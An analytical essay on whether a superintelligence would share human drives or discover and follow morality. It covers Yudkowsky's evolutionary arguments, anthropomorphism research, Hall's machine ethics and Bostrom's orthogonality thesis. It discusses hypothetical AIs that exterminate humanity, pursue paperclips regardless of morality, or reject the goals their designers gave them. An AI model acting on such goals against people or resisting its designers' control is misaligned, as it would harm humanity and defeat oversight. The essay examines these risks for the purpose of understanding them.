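Humans also tend to believe what suits them. Yudkowsky explained this with a story about four equally able people who want to lead a tribe of hunter-gatherers twenty thousand years ago. One man admits he wants the perks, and nobody supports him. A woman wants to help the tribe and accurately says that she would do about as well as anyone else, but that is a weak promise. Another woman wants the perks and claims she would be the best leader, but her neighbors are good at detecting lies. The other man wants to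 help the tribe and sincerely but wrongly believes that he would be far better than his rivals. He can make the biggest promises without lying, so he has the best chance of winning.

Selection therefore favors people who honestly overrate themselves. Yudkowsky listed three conditions that an evolving population of AIs would have to meet before the same bias appeared:

- They must be able to compete and cooperate.
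- They must be able to lie and to tell the truth.
- They must have something like a face, with outward signs that vary with how strongly they believe what they are saying and that are hard to fake.

He wrote that an AI without such a history would be as likely to bias its beliefs in favor of a tadpole as in its own favor.

He explained rebellion in a similar way. For millions of years, tribal politics strongly affected who got food and mates, so our ancestors evolved emotions that made them notice exploitation, resent it, and want to take the chief's place. An AI has no such past. It might still try to exterminate humanity, but he guaranteed that it would not make self-justifying speeches comparing us to the dinosaurs. His argument gives a good reason not to expect a speech that comes from resentment, but it doesn't support a guarantee. A machine might make a self-justifying speech because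 it was useful, or because it had learned to imitate people who do.

### One organism in 1,024

In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) gave the example of an adaptation that needs ten genes, each carried independently by half the members of a species. The chance that an organism has all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. A new gene that helped only organisms with the full set would rarely help, so selection would hardly favor it.

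Yudkowsky's later essay *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* explains that complex adaptations must instead evolve gene by gene. If gene B works only in combination with gene A, then A has to become nearly universal before B gives much of an advantage. If nine of an adaptation's ten genes have already spread to everyone and the tenth has reached half the population, then half the organisms have the complete adaptation, and selection can readily favor the tenth gene.

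Members of a sexually reproducing species share their complex machinery and differ mostly in details. One robin may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. Yudkowsky applied this to human emotions, writing that people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions. Psychologists dispute how uniform the expressions are.

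The calculation explains why humans are alike. It doesn't apply directly to machines, because programs do not inherit genes from a shared pool, but it does reduce how much we can learn about minds in general from our experience of other people. Until recently, every mind that anyone had ever talked to was human, and nearly all of those people could get angry. If all those people inherited the same machinery, they count as only one example of a mind that gets angry, so their number is not strong evidence that minds in general get angry.

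### The space of possible minds

Yudkowsky pictured "mind design space" as a map of possible minds, with a tiny circle for humans and a slightly larger one around it for all biological life. He wrote that you might have more in common with a petunia than one AI design has with another. You and the petunia get energy from essentially the same molecular machinery, which animals, plants and bacteria share because so much else came to depend on it that it hardly changed in two billion years. Two AI designs need not have a common ancestor, so they may share no such machinery.

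The idea of such a space is older than Yudkowsky's map. In 1984 Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Sussex, published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". Yampolskiy (2014), surveying attempts to describe the space, credits Sloman with setting the task of mapping it with help from several disciplines. Sloman suggested using the concept of a virtual machine, a machine defined by how it works rather than what it is made of. He thought the space had many sharp breaks, so it was a mistake to look for a single line between things with minds and things without them. Yampolskiy treated every mind as a piece of software and concluded that the number of possible minds is infinite.

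People still use the idea as Yudkowsky intended. A talk synopsis published by AISB (2026), a British society for AI research, argues that a wider view of possible minds guards against both anthropomorphizing AI and the opposite mistake of dismissing human thought as merely mechanical.

The wide range of possible minds makes it easier to believe that minds without human drives could exist, but it doesn't show which minds engineers are likely to build. That depends partly on the problems they want a machine to solve, and some problems may lead very different designs to the same solution.

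### Could emotions come as a side effect?

Sloman himself thought emotions were a case of this. Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, traced emotions to interactions between motives, beliefs and perceptions. When something fulfills or violates one motive, or merely seems to, it can disturb the processes that other motives started.

They were building on the work of Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) began with an organism that has many needs, lives in an unpredictable world, and can deal with only one thing at a time. It needs a way to finish with one goal and move on to the next, and a way to interrupt itself when something urgent happens. Simon wrote that this interruption mechanism has the properties people usually ascribe to emotion. For example, if a child runs in front of a delivery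 robot while it is planning a route, something has to interrupt the planning and direct the robot's attention to the child, as fear does in a human driver.

In a message to an internet newsgroup, Sloman (1990) restated the argument, stressing that emotions could arise "incidentally". A machine that handles many changing motives with limited resources needs certain mechanisms, and these can produce emotional states whether or not its designer wanted them. Sloman thought that feeling an emotion would require further mechanisms for self-monitoring, and that nausea or being startled would require a body like ours or a simulation of one. But he thought an almost bodiless intelligence could be excited about a mathematical discovery and then bitterly disappointed when it failed. According to *Analysis of a model of emotions*, many theorists have extended the argument from animals to machines that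 work under similar conditions.

Sloman's word exposes a gap in Yudkowsky's argument. Complex machinery does not appear in a program unless something puts it there, but a side effect of other machinery can appear without being designed, as heat does in a car engine. An engineer who gives a robot a good way of handling interruptions may unintentionally also give it something like fear.

Simon's problem explains why an agent must be able to drop what it is doing, but not why it would have the whole range of human drives and emotions, such as a desire for status or resentment of its owner. Yudkowsky's punched AI has a simple version of Simon's mechanism, because its focus of attention shifts when the fist lands. Yudkowsky thought the reaction would end there, but Sloman would expect more to follow in a machine with many motives, because the interruption would disturb whatever else the machine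 was trying to do.

How much more would follow depends on the design. In *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) planned an artificial agent that would handle motives somewhat as people do, with many independent motives and no single one controlling the rest. Yudkowsky's AI ranks everything by how well it serves the AI's final goals, so the AI has a standard people lack for settling conflicts. But its subgoals would still compete for processing time, which is limited even for a superintelligence.

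A machine might also lack human emotions but need something that serves the same function. Moss (2016), in *Genes, affect, and reason*, acknowledged that many people believe a robot needs something like feelings to narrow down its otherwise endless options, but argued that engineers cannot easily give it humanlike ones. In living things, feelings belong to evolved biological systems that go back to the simple movements of single cells. Moss predicts in his subtitle that robot intelligence will be "nothing like human intelligence".

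### What if engineers bred an AI?

Evolution is an obvious way a machine could acquire drives. Engineers can breed programs by copying them with random changes, testing the copies and keeping the best. Some people told Yudkowsky that this was the only way anyone would build an AI, and that AIs would therefore end up with our instincts.

He replied that he had no intention of using evolution, and that breeding produces only what the test rewards. Suppose engineers breed an AI by having programs play chess and copying the winners. It would evolve an instinct to protect its pawns, which are in danger in every game, but not its own memory, which is never in danger. It would also lose any desire to reproduce that its designers had given it. Programs reproduce only by winning, so that desire adds nothing to the desire to win, and random changes would eventually reduce the AI's goals to "Win at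 chess".

Engineers can also test one component of a program at a time, while natural selection has to test whole animals. It cannot try out ten livers in one body and keep the best. An AI that was improving itself could think about each change before making it. Yudkowsky expected breeding to be useful mainly for very primitive AIs.

This is a good answer to the claim that a bred AI must have human instincts, but it doesn't rule out selfishness. Yudkowsky warned it would be much easier to breed purely selfish AIs, especially if the builders believed all altruism is selfishness underneath. He thought a machine whose only final goal was its own good would be selfish in the way a bacterium is, because it would lack the other instincts that limit selfishness in people. He concluded that evolution was not a safe way to build an AI. He wrote that a superintelligence bred with sheer computing power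 and a test such as chess would probably not be Friendly, and that he did not know what it would be.

This also counts against Moravec's hope for robots that compete and evolve in space. Such conditions would tend to favor robots that looked after themselves, but would give no advantage to robots that were fond of their human ancestors.

### What if the builders copy us?

The argument assumes that the builders do not copy human motives into the machine, deliberately or by accident. Moravec's household robots love their owners because programmers made them that way, and the argument from complex adaptations gives no reason to doubt that they could. Kurzweil expected engineers to model new minds on the human brain. A close enough copy of someone's brain would have that person's temper and vanity, even though the copy itself had not evolved.

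Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would design the goal system themselves, and that the AI would use human writing as information about people. He mentioned in a footnote that an AI might instead copy behavior from that writing. This was about two decades before companies began training AI systems on much of the text on the internet. When attacked, he wrote, a fairly stupid AI might find "punch back" in its memories of human literature and do it at once. He considered such an AI dangerous because it would not know which response suited the situation. It might just as easily go for the attacker's throat, or start crying and complain that the attacker no longer loved it.

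## Does the habit of seeing human minds everywhere discredit these expectations?

Yudkowsky also used evolution to explain why so many people expect human drives in machines. In his 2006 chapter, he pointed out that our ancestors had to predict one another to compete and cooperate, and that every powerful intelligence they met was human. They evolved to predict others by putting themselves in the other person's place, which works because the two brains are alike. When the other mind is not like ours, the method still produces an answer, and the answer feels just as natural.

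Yudkowsky's best example of this comes from biology. His 2008 essay *Anthropomorphic Optimism* describes how some biologists before 1966 believed that predators would limit their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. In a laboratory, Michael Wade later created the very unusual conditions under which selection might favor insect groups with few adults. The adults adapted by eating eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. A reader commented that human societies short of resources had often enslaved their neighbors and left infants to die, so the biologists had not been projecting human nature in general. Yudkowsky replied that anthropomorphism usually means projecting the habits of one's own society.

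### The monster and the torn dress

Covers of old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. A giant insect with its own evolutionary history has no reason to desire human women. Yudkowsky thought the artists had probably not considered the alien's mind at all, and doubted they had reasoned that all minds are alike. The artist found the woman sexy and treated this as a fact about her alone, though it depended partly on his own mind. The probability theorist E. T. Jaynes called this kind of error the mind projection fallacy. Moravec may have made it when he predicted that robots would find their human ancestors interesting, but nobody can tell from the prediction alone.

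Yudkowsky then imagined challenging the illustrator, who replies that once the alien has met some humans, it will notice that their skin is softer and nicer than a shell and will re-engineer itself to like soft skin. But an alien that likes hard shells has no wish to start liking soft skin. The illustrator has only moved his own taste from the conclusion into one of the steps, so the conclusion sounds like one that any intelligent being might reach. Yudkowsky called this a "fallacy-at-one-remove" and warned that a longer argument has more steps where it can happen.

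The idea is useful but easy to misuse, because people often think of good reasons only after someone challenges them. The illustrator's defense fails because one of its steps is false, and it would still fail if he had thought of it before he started drawing.

### God and a supercomputer called Uncomp

Yudkowsky's experimental evidence came from two Cornell University psychologists. In *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, Barrett and Keil (1996) asked whether people who say God has no human limits also think of God that way when they follow a story.

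They divided 52 students into three groups. The first group, of 22, listened to eight short stories about God. In one, a boy has trapped his leg between two rocks in a river and starts to pray. God is answering another prayer elsewhere, and before long pushes one of the rocks so that the boy can get free. After each story, the students heard a series of statements and had about two seconds to mark whether the story had included each one. Of the 66 statements, 44 concerned ordinary facts. The correct answer to the other 22 was always no, because each added a human limit that the story had not mentioned, for example that God "had just finished answering another prayer" before helping the boy.

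In a questionnaire, 17 of 18 students agreed that God can do several mental activities at once, and nobody said that God is in only one place at a time. But the group got 38.8 per cent of the human-limit statements right, compared with 86.2 per cent of the ordinary ones. A second group, of 15, first answered five questions in writing about what God can do, and then got 47.3 per cent of the human-limit statements right.

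The remaining 15 students heard nearly the same stories with a supercomputer called Uncomp in place of God. The United Nations had built Uncomp to keep the peace and do good, and its sensors covered every square centimeter of the Earth. It had no central processor and could do many things in many places at once. Fourteen of the 15 students got full marks on a quiz about this description. They then got 49.1 per cent of the human-limit statements right, compared with 81.5 per cent of the ordinary ones. Some remembered Uncomp moving from place to place, which the description had ruled out.

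Yudkowsky considered this the key result, because it suggested that people who know an AI is unlike a human still picture it as one. The evidence is weaker than he implied. A student who guessed on every human-limit statement would get about half right, so the Uncomp score might partly reflect confusion. The score for God, by contrast, was reliably below half. Barrett and Keil thought the description of Uncomp might have been too new and complicated for most students to apply.

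In a second experiment, 81 other students had the stories in front of them and could take as long as they liked. Barrett and Keil divided each student's score on the human-limit statements by their score on the ordinary ones, so 100 per cent would mean the student did equally well on both.

| Main character | Adjusted score |
|---|---|
| Superman | 46% |
| God, with instructions to think of God as "radically different from a human" | 56% |
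| God | 62% |
| God, after students had rated God's powers | 77% |
| Mog, Beebo and Swek, three invented beings | 93% |

Telling students that God was radically different from a human did not help. The difference between 56 and 62 per cent was not statistically significant. The mistakes nearly disappeared with Mog, Beebo and Swek, whose powers Barrett and Keil described on a sheet students could consult. If this carries over to machines, a general warning that a superintelligence will not be human may do little good. People would need a specific description of what drives it, and around 2000 nobody could provide one.

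Finally, 13 students retold four of the stories in their own words. Half of the 52 retellings added a human limit, such as God being unable to hear two birds over the noise of a jet. Only two added a detail that made God less human. The students had not seen any of the statements, so the statements cannot have prompted these additions.

All these tests concerned limits such as being in one place, needing to see or hear, and doing one task at a time. None measured what motives people attributed to God or Uncomp. Uncomp's description even included "a program for ethics" and another for emotions, so a student who pictured it as kind would have been following the description. The experiments therefore support Yudkowsky's warning only indirectly. If people unintentionally attribute human limits to a mind they have just described as limitless, they may attribute human motives to it too.

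Other research on religion makes this plausible. *Attributes of God* (2016) reports that people ascribed psychological properties to God more readily than physiological ones. *Good Gods Almighty* (2019), an analysis of ideas about gods from 20 countries, found that people were more likely to regard a god as morally good if it was less humanlike. So people can stop picturing a human figure and still expect goodness, much as Moravec did with his robots in space.

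### When people see a mind in a machine

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposed three factors that determine when people anthropomorphize. People draw on what they know about humans, which comes to mind most easily when a thing looks or sounds human. They also want to understand and predict the thing. Finally, they want company, so they are more likely to see a person in a thing when they lack human contact.

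According to *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, the wish to predict an agent's behavior has more effect on whether people see it as human when they are anxious about an uncertain agent and think it important to know what it will do. Both conditions hold for a superintelligence, which nobody has observed and which might decide everyone's future. The theory therefore implies that people who speculate about one will be strongly tempted to imagine it with a human mind.

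When psychologists ask directly, most people ascribe little feeling to chatbots. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), 975 Americans rated the mental capacities of 26 entities, including AI systems, animals and objects. They thought ChatGPT was about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. They rated AI systems somewhat higher on planning, working toward goals and self-control, but even the highest-rated system scored only about as high as the lowest-rated animal.

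A short video can shift such beliefs a little. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 470 participants watched either no video or a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. They then rated how far they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had seen the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, against 2.40 for everyone else. For a group of capacities that included emotions and having intentions, the averages were 2.15 and 1.62. The effect appeared again nine months later with 604 new participants, but the ratings stayed near the bottom of the scale.

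Low ratings do not prove that the habit is absent, since Barrett and Keil's students also gave the correct answers when asked directly. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review that found users ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledge lack them.

Friendliness seems to encourage the habit more than ability does. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, varied how warm, capable and empathetic chatbots were across more than 2,000 conversations with 115 people. A chatbot's warmth and its apparent grasp of what people were thinking and feeling predicted how humanlike they found it, but its competence did not. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people see a human in anything intelligent, although these chatbots were much less capable than a superintelligence.

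People can also miss a goal that a machine does have. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), 22 people talked with Day, a chatbot whose designers had given it goals for the conversation. When one participant learned of this afterwards, they responded, "I had no clue". Someone who imagines a chatbot as a friend may overlook the goals its designers gave it.

Readiness to see a mind in an AI can also lead to quite different feelings about the AI. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments for *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, in which 2,702 people read descriptions of an AI. Describing it as autonomous (able to govern itself) did more to make people see AI as a threat than describing it as sentient (able to feel), but the sentient description did more to make them think that AI deserves moral concern.

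### What follows from finding a bias

Even if this habit fully explains why someone expects a superintelligence to love us, the expectation could still be true. Philosophers call rejecting a belief merely because of its origin the genetic fallacy. In his 2008 essay *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky gave the example of the chemist August Kekulé, who first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. Dreams are a poor guide to chemistry, but chemists have since collected so much evidence for the ring that the dream no longer matters. Where such evidence is missing, Yudkowsky thought, an unreliable origin is a good reason to re-examine a belief.

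An example with invented numbers shows how far a bias can discredit an expectation. Suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance that a superintelligence would be kind, and then hear that a thoughtful person expects it to be. If such people expect kindness 90 per cent of the time when it is true and 30 per cent of the time when it is false, your estimate should rise to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or about 43 per cent. You then learn that they would expect kindness 90 per cent of the time either way, because they are imagining themselves in the machine's place. Their opinion is therefore not evidence for or against kindness, and your estimate should return to 20 per cent, not to zero. Whether 20 per cent was a sensible place to start depends on other arguments, such as Yudkowsky's about how evolution produces drives.

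The same calculation applies to fear. The loving household robot and the vengeful computer network both have human feelings, so the habit could produce either, and finding it gives no reason to prefer one forecast to the other. Nor does it support a third forecast, that a superintelligence will be indifferent to us. Someone who infers indifference from people's tendency to imagine love or hatred is still basing the forecast on the bias, only in reverse, a mistake Yudkowsky warned against with the phrase "reversed stupidity is not intelligence".

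He was less even-handed in the comments under *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, where he wrote that people could throw out all "vaguely optimistic arguments" about how friendly someone's AI design would be. That is fair if the arguments are vague, but then vague pessimistic arguments should be thrown out too. Moravec and Kurzweil also gave specific causes, deliberate programming and the copying of human brains. A critic has to show that these would not work, regardless of how the two men came up with them.

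Ascribing goals to a machine is not always a mistake. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires is often the best way to predict its behavior. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats whether a system really has such states as a separate question, to be settled for each capacity in turn. Yudkowsky and Bostrom themselves ascribed a goal to the paperclip maker. They objected to the assumption that the goal is a human one.

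The biologists who expected predators to restrain themselves had a bias, but the evidence against their prediction came from Wade's experiment, in which the insects ate the larvae. Nobody in 2006 could run a comparable experiment on a superintelligence, so anyone who wanted to know what one would do had to examine the arguments.

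## Would a more intelligent mind not discover what is right and do it?

Moravec and Kurzweil expected machines to treat us well because the machines would be like us. Another argument for a kind superintelligence does not depend on this likeness. People reasoned their way to some of their moral views, such as that slavery is wrong, but it took them a very long time. According to this argument, a mind that reasoned far better could reach such views sooner and go further, and it would act on what it saw was right. Yudkowsky's account of how evolution produces drives does not answer this argument, because an optimist can agree that a machine would have no inborn anger or vanity and expect it to behave better as a result.

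The argument has five premises:

1. There are moral truths, and reasoning can find them.
2. A more intelligent mind finds them more reliably.
3. Any mind that sees that an act is right has some motive to do it.
4. That motive outweighs the mind's other motives.
5. What morality requires is good for humans.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. Even at 95 per cent each, it is only 77 per cent. If the argument fails, designers might still make a superintelligence benevolent, but they could not count on its intelligence to make it so.

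The early warnings dealt mostly, and briefly, with the step from seeing what is right to wanting to do it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that an AI would have to care about our moral judgements as well as understand them, and his cheesecake parody of 2006 applies here too. Bostrom granted in 2003 that a superintelligence would be better than us at finding moral truth, if there is any, but he hardly argued that a mind could find it and have no desire to act on it.

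His argument that an agent keeps its top goal doesn't fill the gap, because it covers only an agent that is deciding whether to change its goal. Someone who comes to see that paperclips are worthless hasn't decided to see it, just as a student doesn't decide to find a proof convincing.

### A conscience for machines

In *Ethics for Machines*, one of the two web texts on Yudkowsky's 2001 reading list, the nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall (2000) compared moral codes to grammars. He thought the human brain is innately ready to learn a moral code, much as it is ready to learn a language, and that the codes evolve as cultures compete. The rules that matter most make people act against their own interest. In a fishing village, for example, each fisherman gains by taking a little more than his share, but if they all do it, the fish disappear. A village whose people feel bound by a rule against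 overfishing will do better than its neighbors, even if nobody there can explain the rule.

Hall rejected much of the argument that intelligence brings goodness, though people sometimes count him among its supporters. He wrote that his theory no more supports absolute right and wrong than evolution leads to one perfect animal. In his view there are only better and worse moral codes, which he judged by how well they make a society prosper. He also didn't think that a brilliant mind must care. He called it "blatantly stupid" to build superhuman sociopaths, a warning that would be unnecessary if intelligence ruled them out. He was already worried about corporations, because they were growing in power without growing in moral wisdom. He wanted engineers to study the human moral sense closely enough to build something like it into machines.

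He thought that any AI at least as intelligent as we are would see why creatures who deal with one another need morality, and would thank us for its conscience instead of looking for ways around it. It would not accept special rules in our favor, since a mind cleverer than ours would find the loopholes. The ethics we gave it would therefore have to be as valuable to machines as to people. AIs without a conscience would eventually evolve one, but only after many of their societies had wasted themselves in fighting, and he did not want to wait for that. If all went well, he believed, the machines would become our moral superiors, and we had a duty to create them.

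This is a good reason for a machine to want a conscience when it lives among others about as strong as itself. The fishing rule benefits the boats because each depends on what the others do. Bostrom's first superintelligence might have no rival, and would gain little from a reputation for fairness among people who could neither help nor hurt it.

In *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*, Peter Voss attacked the essay from the other side, complaining that Hall had ruled out a morality derived by reason and overlooked how much high-level intelligence matters to morality. He also accused Hall of confusing description with prescription, which was a strong objection. Hall's signs of a successful moral code include large numbers and military power. A code that helped a nation conquer its neighbors would do well by that standard, but few people would call it good for that reason.

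Hall later put more weight on intelligence as a source of morality. According to the summary of *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, people have become better because they have become smarter, and machines free of our animal heritage will go further. In a lecture with the same title as the essay, he expected AIs to be "essentially the only really moral creatures" within fifty years, if people started them off with the right traits. But his essay of 2000 offers some evidence against a link between knowledge and virtue. He wrote there that ethics had made only modest progress during four decades of astonishing science, and he called the twentieth century the "Genocide Century".

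### What Yudkowsky believed in 1997

Unlike Hall, Yudkowsky had once accepted the whole argument. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky (2008) reconstructed a proof he had worked out in 1997, as a teenager, that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do. According to the proof, if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so no choice is better than any other and we can ignore that case. If life has a meaning, people have failed to agree on it for thousands of years, so we need a superintelligence to find it. By the same reasoning, critics who warned that the machine might wipe out humanity could not consistently object. Either they thought that extinction was right and had no complaint, or they thought that nothing was right and could not say that building the machine was wrong.

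This argument leaves out the possibility that a superintelligence finds out what matters and does not care. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that nothing matters, and that in the other 40 per cent of cases the superintelligence finds out what matters and brings it about, which is worth 100. Building it then has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100, or 40. Raising the chance that nothing matters will shrink this figure but can never make it negative. But if, in a quarter of the cases where something matters, the machine finds out what it is, does not care, and does damage worth −1,000, the expected value becomes 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.1 × (−1,000), or −70.

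Yudkowsky had left out the case of a machine that knows what is right but does not care. By his own later account, he assumed without noticing that "should" was a kind of pure compelling force, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it. He knew the objection that nobody can derive an "ought" from pure logic. He answered that a similar argument would prove that nothing exists, since every cause needs an earlier cause, yet things do exist. He concluded that morality was a mystery beyond human concepts, perhaps involving new physics, and this gave him another reason to build a superintelligence.

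This story comes only from Yudkowsky, who told it eleven years later. He warned that memory is unreliable, and he could not bear to reread what he had written at the time. He was also telling it as a lesson in how clever people fool themselves, which may have tempted him to make his younger self seem more foolish than he was.

### How he gave it up

According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky's doubt began in 2000 with a seemingly minor point. He thought that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute. By Yudkowsky's own theory, ignoring such a preference would not be wrong in a meaningless world. But people who had it would have a reason to oppose his project, and he did not want to mislead Atkins. So he asked how a programmer could supply a fallback morality in case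 superintelligences did not get their motives from logic alone. This made him think about what somebody would put into the machine, and morality slowly became less mysterious to him.

He did not drop the old belief at once. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he recalled that in 2001 he still regarded Friendly AI as a contingency plan for an unlikely event. If so, he wrote *Creating Friendly AI*, the earliest and longest of the warnings, while still expecting that a superintelligence would probably discover what was right and do it. Even in 2002 he thought that his 1997 plan might have worked.

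Yudkowsky's final break with this idea came from a science-fiction story he never finished. According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, the plot involved a physical effect that made a certain outcome happen by forcing the earlier events that led to it. The effect had no thoughts or desires. Yudkowsky compared it with natural selection and human intelligence, and saw that all three push the future into a small range of possible outcomes. He called anything that does this an optimization process. He then pictured a mind as having one part that predicts the results of each action and another that ranks them. If the ranking changed but the predictions didn't, the same machine would steer the world toward different outcomes.

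A car's navigation system works roughly this way. It will direct you to a hospital or the edge of a quarry, and a more accurate map will get you to either one faster. The map doesn't show whether the destination is the right one.

Yudkowsky later concluded that his own early design would have wiped out humanity for no purpose, turning everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. He was embarrassed that it had taken him six years to see this.

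A reader using the name Roko objected that not every mind works like that, and that his own did not. Yudkowsky replied that he did not think human beings worked that way either. The objection limits what Yudkowsky's insight can establish. If engineers can build a mind whose ranking of outcomes stays the same whatever it learns, then not every mind that sees what is right will want to do it. But a different design might let what the machine learns change what it wants, as seems to happen in people, and Yudkowsky's picture does not show which design engineers will choose.

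### Could one argument move every mind?

Yudkowsky also made the point without relying on a particular design. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, another 2008 essay, he considered all the minds describable in a trillion bits or fewer, of which there are about two to the power of a trillion. A claim about all of them has that many chances to be false, so he thought that for any argument, however good, some possible mind would reject it.

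The counting argument is weaker than it looks, because a rule can hold for any number of cases if there is a reason for it. For example, there are infinitely many triangles on a flat sheet of paper, and the angles of every one add up to 180 degrees.

Yudkowsky's other argument is better. It starts with a machine in which a certain transistor outputs +3 volts when the machine accepts an argument. An engineer could build a nearly identical machine with a trapdoor under that transistor, from which a little gray man climbs out at the critical moment and sets the output to −3 volts. The second machine rejects the argument, and no law of physics prevents anyone from building it. Yudkowsky thought that people who find this hard to accept are imagining a ghost inside the machine that reads the program and overrules it when it is unreasonable. The machine contains only the program. In his words, compulsion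 is "a property of minds that process arguments" and not of the arguments.

*No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* notes that Yudkowsky meant his point to cover mathematics and science as well, correcting readers who thought his essay refuted the idea of moral truths. In one of his examples, someone draws four red balls and one white one from a barrel. Most people would expect the next ball to be red, and a standard formula puts the chance at 5/7. A mind that started from different assumptions about the barrel could follow the rules of probability just as strictly and arrive at 2/7. There is still a fact about what is in the barrel, and in the same way, a mind that rejects a moral argument does not show that the argument is wrong.

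Capable minds are pushed to agree about physics because mistakes about it make them fail, but nothing similar pushes them to agree about what to want. An optimist might object that a mind that cannot accept a sound proof is defective, and so not very intelligent. This is a good answer for factual beliefs. A mind that expects white balls from a barrel of mostly red ones will lose its bets, and one that gets its physics wrong will fail at nearly everything it tries, so a superintelligence would have to be right about such things. But a machine that knows cruelty is wrong and doesn't mind being cruel need not fail at anything it is trying to do, so nothing that happens to it will expose a mistake.

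### Hume and the amoralist

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that a belief alone never moves anyone to act. If you believe there is soup in the kitchen, you will go and get it only if you want soup. Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. A person could have that preference without being wrong about any fact.

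Later defenders of Hume have used an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. If the man takes margarine and the detective writes "butter", the detective should correct his record. But if butter is on the man's own list, he should change what is in the basket. A belief is like the detective's record because it has to fit the world, whereas a desire is like the shopping list because the world has to fit it. On this view, making a machine better at forming accurate beliefs does not change what it desires.

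But moral beliefs seem different from beliefs about soup. If a friend tells you that eating meat is seriously wrong, and then orders a steak without reluctance, you will wonder whether she meant it. Motivational internalism is the view that you are right to wonder, because sincerely judging an act right brings some motive to do it. The motive may be weak, and laziness or fear may outweigh it.

The test case is the amoralist, someone who agrees that an act is wrong, understands what that means, and does not care at all. If such a person is possible, internalism is false. Internalists usually reply that the amoralist is not making a moral judgement. They say that when he calls stealing wrong, he means only that other people call it wrong, just as an atheist can report what a church forbids. Other internalists accept that he means it but say that he is irrational. Psychopaths are the obvious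 real candidates, but philosophers disagree about whether psychopaths fully understand moral words.

Internalism alone does not establish the optimist's conclusion about a superintelligence. Suppose the paperclip maker uses our moral judgements only to predict us. An internalist may give the usual reply, that it has never sincerely judged anything to be right. This reply saves internalism, but the machine goes on making paperclips. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in "Is superintelligence necessarily moral?" (2024), likewise argues that people who infer good behavior from internalism misunderstand what it implies. The optimist would also have to show that a superintelligence must make sincere moral judgements, which does not follow from internalism.

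### If Hume was wrong

Bostrom's conference paper barely argued for the claim that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal. He returned to the claim nine years later in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), noting that Hume's view would support it. Because many philosophers reject Hume's view, he also gave three ways the claim could be true without it.

The simplest of the three arguments is that the agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override its moral motive. Even if believing "this is wrong" gives a machine a motive to stop, a machine that wants paperclips badly enough will go on making them, as a heavy smoker may sincerely want to stop and still light a cigarette. This is also the best of the three arguments, because it is compatible with everything the optimist claims except that the moral motive must outweigh the rest. An optimist could reply that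 moral reasons always win in a fully rational mind, or that moral insight would wear the rival desire away. Each reply needs its own argument. Human behavior gives little support to either, though humans are hardly fully rational.

Bostrom also suggested that a mind could become arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that are supposed to motivate it. This is hard to reconcile with what he had granted in 2003, since a mind that had missed all the moral truths would have a large gap in its knowledge. The example of the atheist makes the suggestion more plausible. A machine needs to know what people consider wrong in order to predict them, but it can know that in complete detail without holding any moral beliefs of its own. Whether it could avoid such beliefs depends on what moral truths are like. If they resemble theorems that anyone can prove from a few obvious assumptions,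 it would be strange for a superintelligence to miss them.

Finally, he suggests that engineers might build an intelligence so alien that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires, so no theory about how beliefs produce desires would apply to it.

This is the least supported of the three suggestions. Bostrom gave no example of a system without beliefs and desires and only said what would follow if someone could build one. The effect in Yudkowsky's story would be one, but it is fictional. Anything that plans has to keep track of how the world is and which results it is aiming at, which is close to what we mean by having beliefs and desires.

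Bostrom then considered a stronger objection, that moral facts motivate everyone who fully comprehends them. He answered that a machine might be superb at planning yet lack whatever faculty full comprehension requires. That is a fair reply, and the danger does not depend on how we define "comprehend". If understanding morality includes being moved by it, then a superintelligence that is not moved by morality does not understand it, but is just as dangerous.

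### Can reason choose the goal?

Immanuel Kant gave reason a much larger role than Hume did. He thought a fully rational being acts only on principles it could want everyone to follow. In his best-known example, a man borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing he won't. If everybody did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the trick would no longer work. If Kant was right and very intelligent minds are rational in his sense, a superintelligence would be far more moral than any human.

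Designers would then have less control over it, because on reflection it could reject a goal they had given it. Bostrom's 2003 assurance that a friendly top goal would last depends on minds not doing this.

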